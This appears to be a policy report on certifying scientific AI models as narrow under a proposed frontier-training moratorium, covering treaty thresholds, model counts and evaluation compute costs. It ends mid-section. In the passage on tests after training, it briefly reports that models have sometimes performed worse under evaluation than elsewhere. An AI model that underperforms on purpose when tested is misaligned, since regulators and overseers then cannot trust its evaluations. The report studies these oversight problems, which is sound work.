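# The cost and throughput of certifying scientific AI models as narrow

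## What would have to be certified under a narrow exemption?

A moratorium on frontier AI training is a legal halt to training the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models. Advocates usually want it to last until researchers know how to build stronger systems safely. No such moratorium exists yet, but in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a US bill that would ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department has written safety rules (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

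Few advocates of a moratorium want it to cover every model. Many scientific models do a single job, such as predicting the shape of a protein or next week's weather, and halting them would sacrifice medical and scientific benefits for little gain in safety. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, counts the loss of such benefits among the main drawbacks of any broad restriction. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, would allow training runs "aimed at narrow, safe domains" if monitors can verify that the chips are running only approved work. A narrow exemption of this kind lets a developer train or use a model during the moratorium because the model's abilities stay within one domain. Certification is the regulator's decision, based on documents, tests or both, about which models qualify.

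### The draft agreement and its thresholds

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty with commentary. The authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that has long warned of human extinction from superintelligent AI. Under their draft, the United States and China lead a coalition of states. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work, and an Executive Council, initially made up of only those two countries, can veto the Technical Body's decisions. The authors call their numerical limits best guesses and leave much of the detail to later annexes.

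The limits are in floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of the computation used to train a model. A training run above 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, needs approval. The draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold, unless a carve-out applies. Post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, has a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, and any training of a model older than the agreement counts as post-training. A laboratory that adapts an existing language model to chemistry therefore has a tenth of the computation allowance of one that trains a model from scratch.

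| Size of the run | Approximate H100-hours | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Under 2,800 | No report and no approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | 2,800 to 280,000 | Advance report, written approval, monitoring |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Over 28,000 | Ban |
| Any run above 10^24 FLOP | Over 280,000 | Ban, unless a carve-out applies |

An H100-hour is one hour of work by one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The conversions use Scher and colleagues' estimate that 16 of these chips, running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban begins a little below that level. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, a well-funded university laboratory owns about 16 H100s, so it could cross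 the lower limit, the Monitored Threshold, in just over a week.

The Technical Body can change these thresholds and would probably lower them, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of a threefold saving each year; Barnett gives a range from threefold to sixtyfold. At the threefold rate, keeping the Monitored Threshold at the same level of ability would mean lowering it to about 3 × 10^21 FLOP after one year and 10^21 after two. Scientific runs that had needed no permission would then need it. The draft also restricts research on better algorithms, partly to slow the fall in the thresholds.

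The draft controls training runs, and its definition of a run affects every later estimate of workload. The definition includes pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches over training settings. On a plain reading, a developer who pre-trains a model and then fine-tunes it twice, with each of the three runs above 10^22 FLOP, needs three approvals for what a scientist would call one model.

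### How a run gets approval

Article IV of the draft lays out the procedure for runs above the Monitored Threshold. Before training starts, the state where the run will take place sends the Technical Body a report with all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Staff of the Technical Body read the data under supervision, either at the training facility or through a secure channel, and the system logs their access. They may ask for further documents, and they may refuse the run if they cannot see enough. They also agree in advance on a set of small changes that the developer may make during the run but must report.

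Inspectors representing the United States and China grant approval on site at the facility. Both sides must consent in writing before training begins, and either can demand changes. The inspectors check that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the Technical Body maintains. This could be awkward for science, because a weather model with a new architecture, even if its forecasts were harmless, could not be trained above 10^22 FLOP until the Technical Body had added that architecture to the list.

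The Technical Body may monitor the run once it is under way. On request, it receives the finished model and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If it sees worrying abilities or behaviour, it can order a pause in that run or in a whole class of runs.

An earlier text of *Article IV*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a developer automatic approval if the agency did not reply within 30 days. The agency could extend that period as often as it liked, but states could appeal against excessive delay. The November 2025 draft has neither the deadline nor the appeal, so a training run cannot proceed until the agency approves it. That is a reasonable choice for a treaty meant to prevent extinction, and it puts the whole burden of delay on the applicant.

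### The carve-outs

Paragraph 4 of Article IV is the closest the draft comes to a narrow exemption. It lets the Technical Body authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General deems safe, subject to the Executive Council's veto. A carve-out can either permit a run above the Strict Threshold, under the Technical Body's oversight, or give a run between the two thresholds a presumption of approval, so that the regulator needs a reason to refuse it.

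Scientific models as such are not on that list. Article VIII of the draft, on restricted research, permits and encourages application-specific work in drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and similar fields, provided it does not advance general cognitive abilities. (The earlier *Article VIII* had no such permission.) But it does not lift the limits on training. A team with a materials model of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would still need the Director-General to deem its activity safe under Article IV.

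Scher and colleagues do not say what a team would have to show to get a carve-out, or what standard of proof it would have to meet. They set no deadline or fee and offer no appeal to a developer who is refused. The Technical Body's regular budget comes from contributions by the members of the Executive Council, so by default American and Chinese taxpayers would fund the reviews. It is also unclear whether a presumption of approval removes the need for the two signatures, whether carved-out runs must keep to the whitelist, and whether a carve-out can lift the 10^23 ceiling on post-training, which paragraph 4 does not mention.

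The largest gap in the draft is that it leaves unclear whether exemptions would be decided by category or by training run. Paragraph 4 provides carve-outs for "activities", which suggests categories such as medical imaging. Approving a category once takes little work, but somebody must still confirm that each run belongs to it, since a developer who wants to train a general model has a strong incentive to describe it as a medical one. The draft is illustrative, and its authors expect negotiators to fill such gaps. How negotiators fill this one would largely determine the cost of the exemption.

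### Review before, during and after training

One way to certify a model is a capability evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do. Such a test might show that a protein model cannot write software or plan an attack, but it comes too late for a training licence because the model must be trained before it can be tested. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer limits based on what a system can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training, so they use computation as a proxy.

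Research on prediction mostly supports them. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a paper on what small training runs reveal about large ones, cites a finding by Lourie and colleagues that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. It also cites a more hopeful result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they predict that data equally well, even if they differ in size and architecture. A regulator could use this to judge a proposed model by an existing one, but only if somebody has already trained an equally good model on the same data. No such model is available when an applicant wants to go beyond existing models.

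A regulator also cannot safely allow the training run and decide afterwards whether the model qualifies. Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists, its owner may be unable to prove to other states that every copy is gone. The weights of the largest open models (the numbers that make up the trained system) fit in about a terabyte. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but only a few are needed to run it. Control therefore has to begin before training, and certification has three stages that use different evidence.

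In a design review, the reviewer examines the data, code, training objective and planned FLOP before the training run, and asks what a model built this way could learn. For some scientific models this gives strong evidence. A network that receives only temperature and pressure readings and returns only forecasts has seen no text and has no way to produce a plan. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, attributes much of the safety of narrow tools to bounded tasks, defined data and measurable outputs, all of which a reviewer can check in the design documents. Design review gives much weaker evidence for a chemistry assistant built on a general language model, because the model already had general abilities before it was trained on chemistry data.

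Checks during the run are meant to confirm that the developer is training the model it declared. Article VII of the draft lists possible methods, including inspectors, cameras, power measurements and rerunning declared workloads. Checkpoints also give the regulator its first chance to test a real model, although a half-trained model may lack abilities that appear later.

Tests after the run examine the finished model. For these the regulator needs elicitation, which means working to bring out a model's best performance, for example by training it further, so that the test does not understate what it can do. Even then the results are uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, and that models in experiments have sometimes performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere. Article XIII of the draft allows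 tests on finished models, but their stated purpose is to show whether the thresholds need revision. The draft has no rule for withdrawing a certificate from a model that fails.

### Generality and hazard

A regulator who asks whether a model is narrow may want to know whether it is general, meaning that its abilities reach beyond the declared domain, or whether it is dangerous inside that domain. The draft contains both tests without separating them. The test in Article VIII is whether work advances general cognitive abilities, while the test in paragraph 4 of Article IV is whether an activity is safe.

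A narrow model can still be dangerous. A model that designs viral proteins may be unable to hold a conversation but could still help someone make a pathogen. A model that only finds more efficient ways to train AI is literally narrow, yet the treaty is meant to prevent it. Conversely, a small language model may cover every subject and be too weak to hurt anyone; Scher and colleagues note that models trained with around 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared innocuous. In their commentary on Article XIII, they anticipate evaluations for dangerous abilities in specific domains, so they do not treat narrowness as proof of safety.

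Generality is hard to define. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) classes most foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses, as narrow because people must prompt or retrain them for each new context. Under that definition, the exemption would cover the systems the moratorium is meant to stop. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that existing legal definitions mostly describe what a model produces, such as text or images, and that few capture generality. The working definition of "narrow" used here, abilities confined to one domain, is easy to apply to a weather model but will be disputed for any model that reads and writes language.

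The two questions also require different work. To rule out generality, an evaluator has to search widely for abilities the model should not have. Ruling out hazard requires specialists who know what harm looks like in the model's field, and the evaluator may have to prompt the model towards dangerous tasks under secure conditions. Certifying both will cost more than certifying either alone, but the virus model would pass if evaluators checked only for generality.

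### Three costs and a queue

Each certificate requires compute, expert labour and calendar time. Compute, measured in H100-hours, is used for running the tests, elicitation and any rerun of the declared training. Labour is the working time of inspectors, evaluators and subject specialists. Calendar time is the wait between application and decision, which can be long even when the work is short, for instance if no inspector is free to travel.

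Whether a regulator can cope depends on the arrival rate, which is the number of models developers submit for certification in a given period, and on throughput, which is the number of decisions the regulator completes in that period. The backlog grows whenever arrivals exceed throughput. If, for illustration, ten applications arrived each month and the regulator decided eight, 24 would be waiting after a year, and a new applicant would join a three-month queue. Because the draft requires consent from both the American and the Chinese inspectors, throughput cannot exceed that of the slower delegation.

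A regulator that falls behind can hire more staff, let the queue grow, or examine some models less closely. It might sort models into risk classes that receive different amounts of scrutiny (tiered certification), or clear most of them on the developer's declaration and fully test only some (sampling-based certification). Lighter scrutiny reduces all three costs, but the regulator then certifies more models as narrow when they are not (false clearances).

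## How many scientific models would need a certificate?

Nobody keeps a register of scientific AI models, so any estimate of how quickly new ones appear has to start from counts that researchers made for other purposes. The best of these counts covers biology. In February 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published a database of 1,196 biological models released since September 2024. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, commissioned the database partly to learn which developers take precautions against misuse.

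### The count in biology

Epoch AI searched two large indexes of scientific papers, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, as well as ChemRxiv, which hosts chemistry preprints. The searches returned about 34,000 papers. A language model discarded those that did not describe training a relevant model, judging first by title and abstract and then by full text. Another language model extracted each system's name, size, training data and other details. The software could not retrieve 643 papers. Staff downloaded 478 of those by hand and left out the other 165, which they would have had to buy individually.

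Researchers then checked 72 models they considered notable, for instance because the paper had more than 100 citations or had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*. The other 1,124 entries are based mostly on machine reading, so some are probably wrong.

The database covers nine categories, which Epoch AI adapted from an index of risky biological tools by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Models for protein engineering and small-molecule design make up nearly half of the entries. Epoch AI left out models that only interpret laboratory data, so the true number of biological models is higher. But it included research agents, some of which are existing language models with special instructions and tools. Building these agents requires no new training, so a regulator that licenses training would not review them.

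The 1,196 also include about 22 frontier language models, such as GPT-5.2, which no regulator would call narrow. Removing them leaves about 1,174 scientific models. Epoch AI does not give the number of frontier language models, but it can be estimated from the percentages Epoch AI reports. Of all the models, 3.2%, or 38, have documented safeguards. Of the models that are not frontier language models, 1.4%, or about 17, have them, which leaves 21 frontier language models with safeguards. Those 21 are 95% of the frontier language models in the database, so the total is about 22.

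Calculating a monthly rate requires the end date of the search, which Epoch AI does not state. It collected citation counts on 2 February 2026 and published later that month, so the data cover about 17 months. That gives 69 models a month, or about 830 a year. A period of 16 or 18 months would give 73 or 65 a month, a small difference given the other uncertainties. Most of the dates are publication dates, but a developer would have to apply before training, months before the paper came out.

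Other counts are lower. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years together. That implies at most 23 a month in those two years. Bessemer Venture Partners' *Building biology native data infrastructure for the AI era*, an investor's article based on Epoch AI's data, counts a little over 380 new models for 2025, or 32 a month, but warns that the data may be incomplete. Some of the difference must be real growth, but a wider search also finds more models. A legal duty to apply for a certificate would reveal still more, because developers would have to identify their own models.

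Most of the applicants would be academics. Universities produced the vast majority of the models in Epoch AI's database, followed by research institutes and companies, although companies lead among the notable models. The United States and China together account for more than half of the models. Of the 865 models with data on their organisations, 29% came from international collaborations. Few applicants would have test results to show, because developers reported a risk assessment or a risk-related evaluation for only 3% of all models, and most of those were frontier language models.

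The main gap in the data is models built in-house by industry, whose number is unknown. Epoch AI says it has limited insight into what biotech and pharmaceutical companies build. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports, for example, that Isomorphic Labs and Nabla do not give outsiders access to their latest models, and that Boltz, the developer of a widely used open model for predicting protein structures, has agreed to train models on Pfizer's private data. A company need not publish anything about such a model, but under the draft agreement it would still need approval for a large enough training run.

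### Counts in the other sciences

There seems to be no comparable census outside biology. The closest is *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a study of half a million papers that counts the distinct foundation models researchers in each field used. It found 139 in physics, 121 in chemistry and 111 in materials science. Because these figures measure use, the physics total would include an image model that physicists borrowed but not a new physics model that nobody had yet used.

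The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, names ten foundation models released in 2025 for physics, astronomy, chemistry and materials science. They include AION-1, which was trained on observations of more than 200 million celestial objects, and MatterGen, Microsoft's generator of new materials. The list is a selection, so it doesn't show how many such models there are in total. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of language models that reason about scientific problems, gives the number of specialised models as "many (> 6)" in one entry, whose examples are mostly from chemistry.

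There appears to be no count of weather and climate models, although individual models are well described. *World Models* (2026), for example, describes Pangu-Weather, whose developers used 39 years of global weather data, and Aurora, which has 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). There is no separate count for medical imaging either. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised 258 AI medical devices of all kinds in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. A device may contain several models, and most of the 258 reached the market as modifications of earlier devices.

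| Field | Nearest figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,174 in about 17 months | Published models in nine categories |
| Physics | 139 | Foundation models used in papers |
| Chemistry | 121 | Foundation models used in papers |
| Materials science | 111 | Foundation models used in papers |
| Weather and climate | None found | |
| Medical imaging | 258 in 2025 | AI medical devices of all kinds |

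Paper counts allow a crude estimate for the other natural sciences. Stanford HAI counted about 80,150 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, of which 28,910 were in the life sciences. Epoch AI's figure of 830 models a year is equivalent to about 29 models for every thousand of those life-science papers. If the other natural sciences produced models at the same rate, the total for all the natural sciences would be about 2,300 a year.

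This is a weak assumption. Many AI papers apply an existing model instead of training one, and the share that do may well differ between protein research and astronomy. The total would be about 1,550 if the other sciences produced half as many models per paper as biology, and about 3,750 if they produced twice as many. The number of papers also grew by 26% between 2024 and 2025. If the number of models grew at the same pace, the 2026 total would be close to 2,900.

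### How many runs cross the thresholds

Most of these models would need no approval under the draft agreement, because they are too small. Epoch AI estimated training compute for only the small part of the database where developers reported enough information, and its estimates range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. At the conversion rate used earlier, the smallest run would take less than two minutes on one H100, and the largest would take about 280,000 H100-hours.

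A rule of thumb helps with the rest. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* gives the usual formula for models built like language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data

For a language model, an example is a token (a word or piece of a word); for a genome model, it may be a single letter of DNA. A model with a billion parameters would have to process about 1.7 trillion tokens to reach the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Most models in the new database have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and few sciences have trillions of tokens of data. The formula can greatly underestimate the compute used by networks that use each parameter many times per example, so a small parameter count alone would not prove that a run was exempt.

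Three models illustrate the range.

| Model | Subject | Training compute (FLOP) | Approximate H100-hours | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNABERT | DNA sequences | 1.1 × 10^20 | 30 | No approval |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 6 × 10^23 | 170,000 | Approval and monitoring |
| Evo 2 | Genomes | 2.2 × 10^24 | 620,000 | Ban, unless a carve-out applies |

DNABERT's developers needed 25 days on eight consumer graphics cards. The figure for Evo 2, a model from the non-profit Arc Institute, comes from the formula. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion base pairs of DNA, according to *AIDO Cell 1.0*, BioAtlas' web guide to biological models. A somewhat different estimation method could change the figure, but it would probably stay above the Strict Threshold of 10^24. Training Evo 2, one of the best-known open models in biology, would therefore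 have been illegal without a carve-out.

The available data support only a rough estimate of how many models cross each line per year. A US executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* later put xTrimoPGLM-100B at about six times that threshold and more than a dozen biological models within a factor of ten of it, so at least 13 models were already above 10^22 FLOP. That is 3.5% of the 368 models in Epoch AI's older, hand-built biology dataset as of June 2025. If the same share applied to 830 new models a year, about 30 a year would be above 10^22 FLOP.

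This estimate has errors in both directions. The 13 come from an early count that misses every large model since, which lowers the share. But the people who built the older dataset looked for important models, which tend to be large, and this raises it. Only 147 of the 368 models had compute estimates. As a share of those, the 13 make up 9%, which would raise the yearly number to about 70. A lower bound can be estimated from the notable models in the new database. Excluding frontier language models, there are about 50, or 35 a year. If a third of these crossed the line and no other models did, the number would be about 12 a year.

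In these sources, Evo 2 is the only model from those 17 months above 10^24, a rate of 0.7 a year. If the number of models falls by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, about five a year would exceed 10^23. Scaling these rates up by the number of papers, as before, gives figures for all the natural sciences.

| Training compute above | Biology, models a year | All natural sciences, models a year |
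|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 30 (range 10 to 70) | 80 (range 30 to 200) |
| 10^23 FLOP | 5 | 13 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.7 | 2 |

The second column may be too high, since the physics and chemistry models that Stanford HAI lists are mostly small. The largest with a stated size, the physics simulator PhysiX, has 4.5 billion parameters. Counts of large models in all fields also suggest that few come from science. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) counts 81 models above 10^23 FLOP by the spring of 2024. Of these, 69 were language models, including a few for protein sequences, and only two came from universities alone.

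The number of large models has grown since then. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, of which only 156 were prominent enough for Epoch's list of notable models. According to the paper, the true number above a threshold well below the frontier could easily be four times its projections. A regulator who planned staffing from lists of notable models would therefore hire too few people.

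Two trends could raise the number of models that need a certificate. Developers are still scaling up, though more slowly than before 2021. Epoch AI estimates that compute has recently grown about 3.7-fold a year for the largest protein language models and 2.2-fold for the largest specialised protein models. The threshold would also fall as algorithms improved. In the table above, the number of models rises about sixfold for each tenfold drop in compute, so if the Technical Body lowered the Monitored Threshold from 10^22 to 10^21 after two years, the 80 models a year could become nearly 500.

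The number of models that need a certificate could also be smaller. Stanford HAI reports that GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million parameters, beat the 40-billion-parameter Evo 2 at predicting the effects of several kinds of genetic variant. Epoch AI thinks that data limit biological models more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for misuse. If so, scientists have less reason to train very large models, and the regulator would have fewer to certify. But some of the most capable models would fall below the threshold, so the regulator would never review them.

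### What counts as one model

All these figures depend on what counts as one model, and the sources define this differently. In its biology database, Epoch AI listed each official size of a model separately and included derivative models, which developers make by training an existing model further. In its projections of large models, it counted only new base models, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further, count as one. The FDA counts devices, and the draft agreement regulates training runs.

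The number of models a laboratory has produced depends on what the regulator counts as a model. Suppose a laboratory trains a protein model in three sizes, fine-tunes the largest for two tasks, and repeats all of this a year later with new data. It has produced one family of models in two versions. Counting each size separately gives six models, and adding the fine-tuned ones gives ten. If the laboratory saved ten checkpoints from each run and the regulator counted every checkpoint as a model, there would be a hundred.

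Scientific models often come in several sizes. Stanford HAI's comparison of protein models includes three sizes of Meta's ESM-2 and three of Profluent's E1. The sizes in a family usually share their data and code, so one design review could cover most of what a reviewer needs to know about all of them. Test results are harder to share, because a larger version may have abilities that a smaller one lacks. A sensible rule might be to test the largest version and let its certificate cover the smaller ones, although a developer would then need a new application to add a larger size.

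Derivatives have a larger effect on the total. Of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database, 253 are fine-tuned versions of another model. Of these, 58 are based on ESM-2 and 15 on ProtBERT, another protein language model. If derivatives were covered by their parent's certificate, the regulator would have about a fifth fewer models to examine, and one examination of ESM-2 would also cover its 58 derivatives.

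Fine-tuning can remove the reason a model was certified. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, and a regulator might well clear the model partly on those grounds. But Epoch AI points out that anyone with the weights can fine-tune such a model on the excluded data and recover the missing ability. The derivative a regulator most needs to see could therefore be one made cheaply from a harmless parent. Letting a derivative inherit its parent's certificate looks safe when the new data are of the same kind as the old, for example when a team adapts ESM-2 to predict how well an enzyme works, but unsafe when the new data are what the parent's developers left out.

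The answer also depends on how compute is counted. In Epoch AI's older dataset, a derivative's training compute includes the compute used to train its base model. By that measure, a student who fine-tuned Evo 2 for an afternoon would have made a model above 10^24 FLOP. The draft has a separate ceiling for post-training, which suggests that only the new compute counts. In that case, the student would need no approval. Most of the 253 derivatives probably wouldn't need it either, since few academic groups could devote 2,800 H100-hours to fine-tuning.

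Developers could also submit scientific models derived from general language models. These are few compared with the thousands of small scientific models, but each could take far more work to assess. Many of the chemistry models in *Reasoning4Sciences* are adapted from Llama or Qwen, two families of general-purpose language models. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, which Teran describes as the company's first domain-specific frontier model, meant for biology and drug discovery.

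Updates also add to the count, though they are easy to overlook. Many scientific models improve when their developers retrain them on new data, and a forecasting service might want to do this every year or every month. Inspectors can agree to small changes in advance, but only within a single training run. A model retrained monthly with more than 10^22 FLOP each time would therefore need twelve approvals a year, even though its users regard it as one model.

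### Three arrival rates

The draft and the counts above suggest three levels of demand, depending on how low the regulator sets the cutoff. The figures are for 2025 and include only models that their developers made public.

| Scenario | Certificates a year | Certificates a month | Plausible range a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the largest runs (above 10^24 FLOP) | 3 | 0.25 | 1 to 10 |
| All monitored runs (above 10^22 FLOP) | 120 | 10 | 45 to 300 |
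| All published models | 2,550 | 210 | 1,800 to 4,000 |

The first scenario starts from two models a year above the Strict Threshold and the second from 80 a year above the Monitored Threshold. In both, half of the models need a second approval for another large run, such as an update or a different size. No source gives the number of qualifying runs per scientific model, so the average of 1.5 approvals per model is a guess. Developers who repeat failed runs or retrain often would raise it. The range for the largest runs is wide because it is based on a single public model. Two or three drug companies with private models of that size could double the number.

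The third scenario adds the FDA's 258 medical devices to the 2,300 models from the natural sciences. It has no compute threshold, and each size variant and derivative needs its own certificate, since Epoch AI's biology database also counts them separately. The draft does not require this, but a regulator might if it decided that compute was a poor guide to danger in biology, or if small models could do what large ones had done a few years earlier.

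A regulator that licensed the use of models as well as their training would also start with a backlog of existing models. That backlog would include the 1,174 biology models that Epoch AI counted from a 17-month period. Two years of releases across all the sciences, at the 2025 rate, would come to about 5,000 models.

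## How much compute does it take to test one model?

Nobody has published how much compute it takes to test whether a scientific model is narrow, because no regulator has yet run such a test. Any estimate has to be based on tests that researchers built for other purposes, mostly to measure how well a model performs its intended task. A certifier would need compute for four things: running the model on a fixed set of inputs, training it further to bring out abilities that a plain run would miss, letting it attempt whole tasks if it can act by itself, and repeating any step that involves chance.

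Many of the published costs come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, an April 2026 review by the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation. The review values an H100-hour at $2.50. Dividing a bill for paid model access by this rate gives only a rough estimate of H100-hours, because the developer's price includes profit.

### Fixed tests

In a fixed test, the model processes a set list of inputs and the evaluator compares its outputs with known answers. This takes very little compute for a small scientific model. According to *ENSEMBITS* (2026), a paper on encoding the changing shapes of proteins, scoring one method against 96 sets of laboratory measurements takes about 40 minutes on ordinary processors. Predicting structures for some 400,000 protein variants first took about two GPU-days (the H100 is a type of GPU), but the researchers could then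 reuse those structures in every later test.

Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026) recorded the H100-hours for each model separately in *Beyond Accuracy*. They tested six foundation models for EEG, the recording of the brain's electrical activity, and one small conventional network on ten datasets, with tasks such as detecting seizures and identifying sleep stages. Running the trained models took between 0.5 and 22 H100-hours each, including tests with added noise and missing electrodes.

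Language models take far more compute to test because they produce their answers one token at a time. HELM, a suite of 42 language tests from 2022, took between 540 and 4,200 GPU-hours for each open model. In chemistry, *Probing Chemical Language Models* (2026) used 135 GPU-hours in total to fine-tune all the specialised models to predict two properties of molecules. It also ran two general language models for comparison. Llama-3.2-3B took 7 GPU-hours, but gpt-oss-20b, a larger open model from OpenAI, took 692. Some of the GPUs were older and slower than an H100, so the figures in H100-hours would be lower. Still, a chemistry assistant built on a large language model could easily take a hundred times as much compute to test as a network that only reads molecules.

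### Elicitation by further training

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) measured the compute needed to elicit a genomic model's abilities. Elicitation took between 0.72 and 28.9 H100-hours, and they concluded that tests of the untuned model had understated its abilities. The larger figure is about 1% of the 2,800 H100-hours needed to reach the Monitored Threshold.

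Testing takes more compute when evaluators have to train the model for many tasks. In the EEG study, training accounted for 838 of the 876 H100-hours.

| EEG model | Parameters | Training (H100-hours) | Running the tests (H100-hours) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet (conventional network) | 3,400 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 5.4 |
| BIOT | 3.2 million | 9.4 | 2.2 | 11.6 |
| LaBraM | 5.8 million | 20.6 | 2.1 | 22.7 |
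| CBraMod | 4.9 million | 37.7 | 1.3 | 39.0 |
| REVE | 69.2 million | 77.0 | 4.1 | 81.1 |
| NeuroRVQ | 5.9 million | 100.8 | 5.6 | 106.4 |
| BrainOmni | 37.8 million | 588.1 | 21.7 | 609.8 |

Širca and colleagues adapted each foundation model twice, first by training only its final layers and then by training the whole network. They did this on ten datasets, each with ten different splits of the subjects into training and test groups, so each model needed at least 200 training runs. The median across the six foundation models is about 60 H100-hours per model.

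Parameter count was a poor guide to how much compute a model took to test. NeuroRVQ has less than a tenth of REVE's parameters but took more compute, and BrainOmni, with about half of REVE's parameters, took over seven times as much. A regulator that used parameter count to plan its testing would often misjudge the compute it needed.

Evaluators also have to find good training settings, since a badly tuned model looks weaker than it is. *GEO-Bench-2* (2025), a set of tests for models that analyse satellite images, allows up to 16 trial settings for each dataset and then requires five repeats of the best one, for a total of up to 21 training runs.

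### The Well and the cost of retraining

The most expensive test of a purely scientific model in the EvalEval Coalition's review is The Well, a 15-terabyte collection of physics simulations. Its 16 datasets range from sound waves passing through a maze to exploding stars. Ohana, McCabe and colleagues (2024) gave each network four successive snapshots of a simulation and had it predict the next.

This procedure tests an architecture, meaning the design of a network, so the evaluator trains a new network from scratch on every dataset. Each training run lasts up to 12 hours on one H100. The evaluator tries five learning rates, which set how far each training step changes the network, and keeps the best. The total for one architecture is:

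16 datasets × 5 learning rates × 12 hours = 960 H100-hours

That is about $2,400 at the review's price. Ohana and colleagues compared four architectures, which brings the full comparison to 3,840 H100-hours.

The physics simulator paper *PhysiX* (2025) counts only the best run for each of eight datasets, which gives a lower figure of 96 H100-hours, or 192 for all sixteen datasets. But an evaluator cannot know in advance which learning rate will work best, so 960 H100-hours is the fairer figure.

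For certification, 960 H100-hours is near the high end, because the regulator would already have a trained model and would usually only need to adapt it, which takes less compute than training from scratch. An evaluator might do both if it suspected that a physics model had picked up abilities outside its declared field. It could train the physics model and a new network of the same design on an unrelated task. If the physics model learned much faster, its earlier training had probably given it something general. Repeating this comparison over many tasks would need a budget on the scale of The Well's.

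Testing a model could take more compute than this figure. The networks had only 15 to 20 million parameters, and Ohana and colleagues stress that they did not choose the settings to reach peak performance. A network with billions of parameters would complete much less training in 12 hours, and a regulator that stopped there might underestimate what the network can do.

### Tests of models that can act

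Some models are agents, which can use tools, write and run code, or carry out a research task over many steps. Testing them means having them attempt such tasks. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, one run through a benchmark costs from $0.12 to $2,829, according to the EvalEval Coalition's review. That is equivalent to between three minutes and 1,130 hours on an H100. Some tests outside the leaderboard cost more, such as PaperBench, in which an agent replicates 20 machine-learning papers. One run costs about $9,500, or 3,800 H100-hours.

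| Benchmark | What the agent does | Cost of one run | Approximate H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 data-analysis tasks | $0.19 to $77 | 0.1 to 31 |
| SciCode | 338 scientific programming problems | $0.12 to $625 | 0.05 to 250 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces the results of 45 papers | $2 to $510 | 1 to 200 |
| GAIA | General tasks for an assistant | $7.80 to $2,829 | 3 to 1,130 |
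| RE-Bench | Seven AI research problems | $140 to $840 | 56 to 336 |

The range is so wide because the cost depends on the model's price, the number of tokens it may use and the scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. One study in the review found a 33-fold difference in cost between agent set-ups on identical tasks. Paying more did not reliably produce better results. On a test of web browsing, one agent completed 40% of the tasks for $1,577 and another completed 42% for $171. An evaluator who wants a model's best performance may therefore have to try several set-ups instead of just picking the most expensive.

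RE-Bench is the most relevant test to a moratorium because it measures whether an agent can do AI research. Most of the compute goes to the AI models that the agent trains during the test, and the range in the table excludes the compute for running the agent itself.

Most scientific models would not incur the cost of agent tests. A weather model, for example, cannot browse the web, so there is no need to test it on web browsing. Agent tests would apply mainly to scientific assistants built on general language models, such as GPT-Rosalind.

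### Repeats

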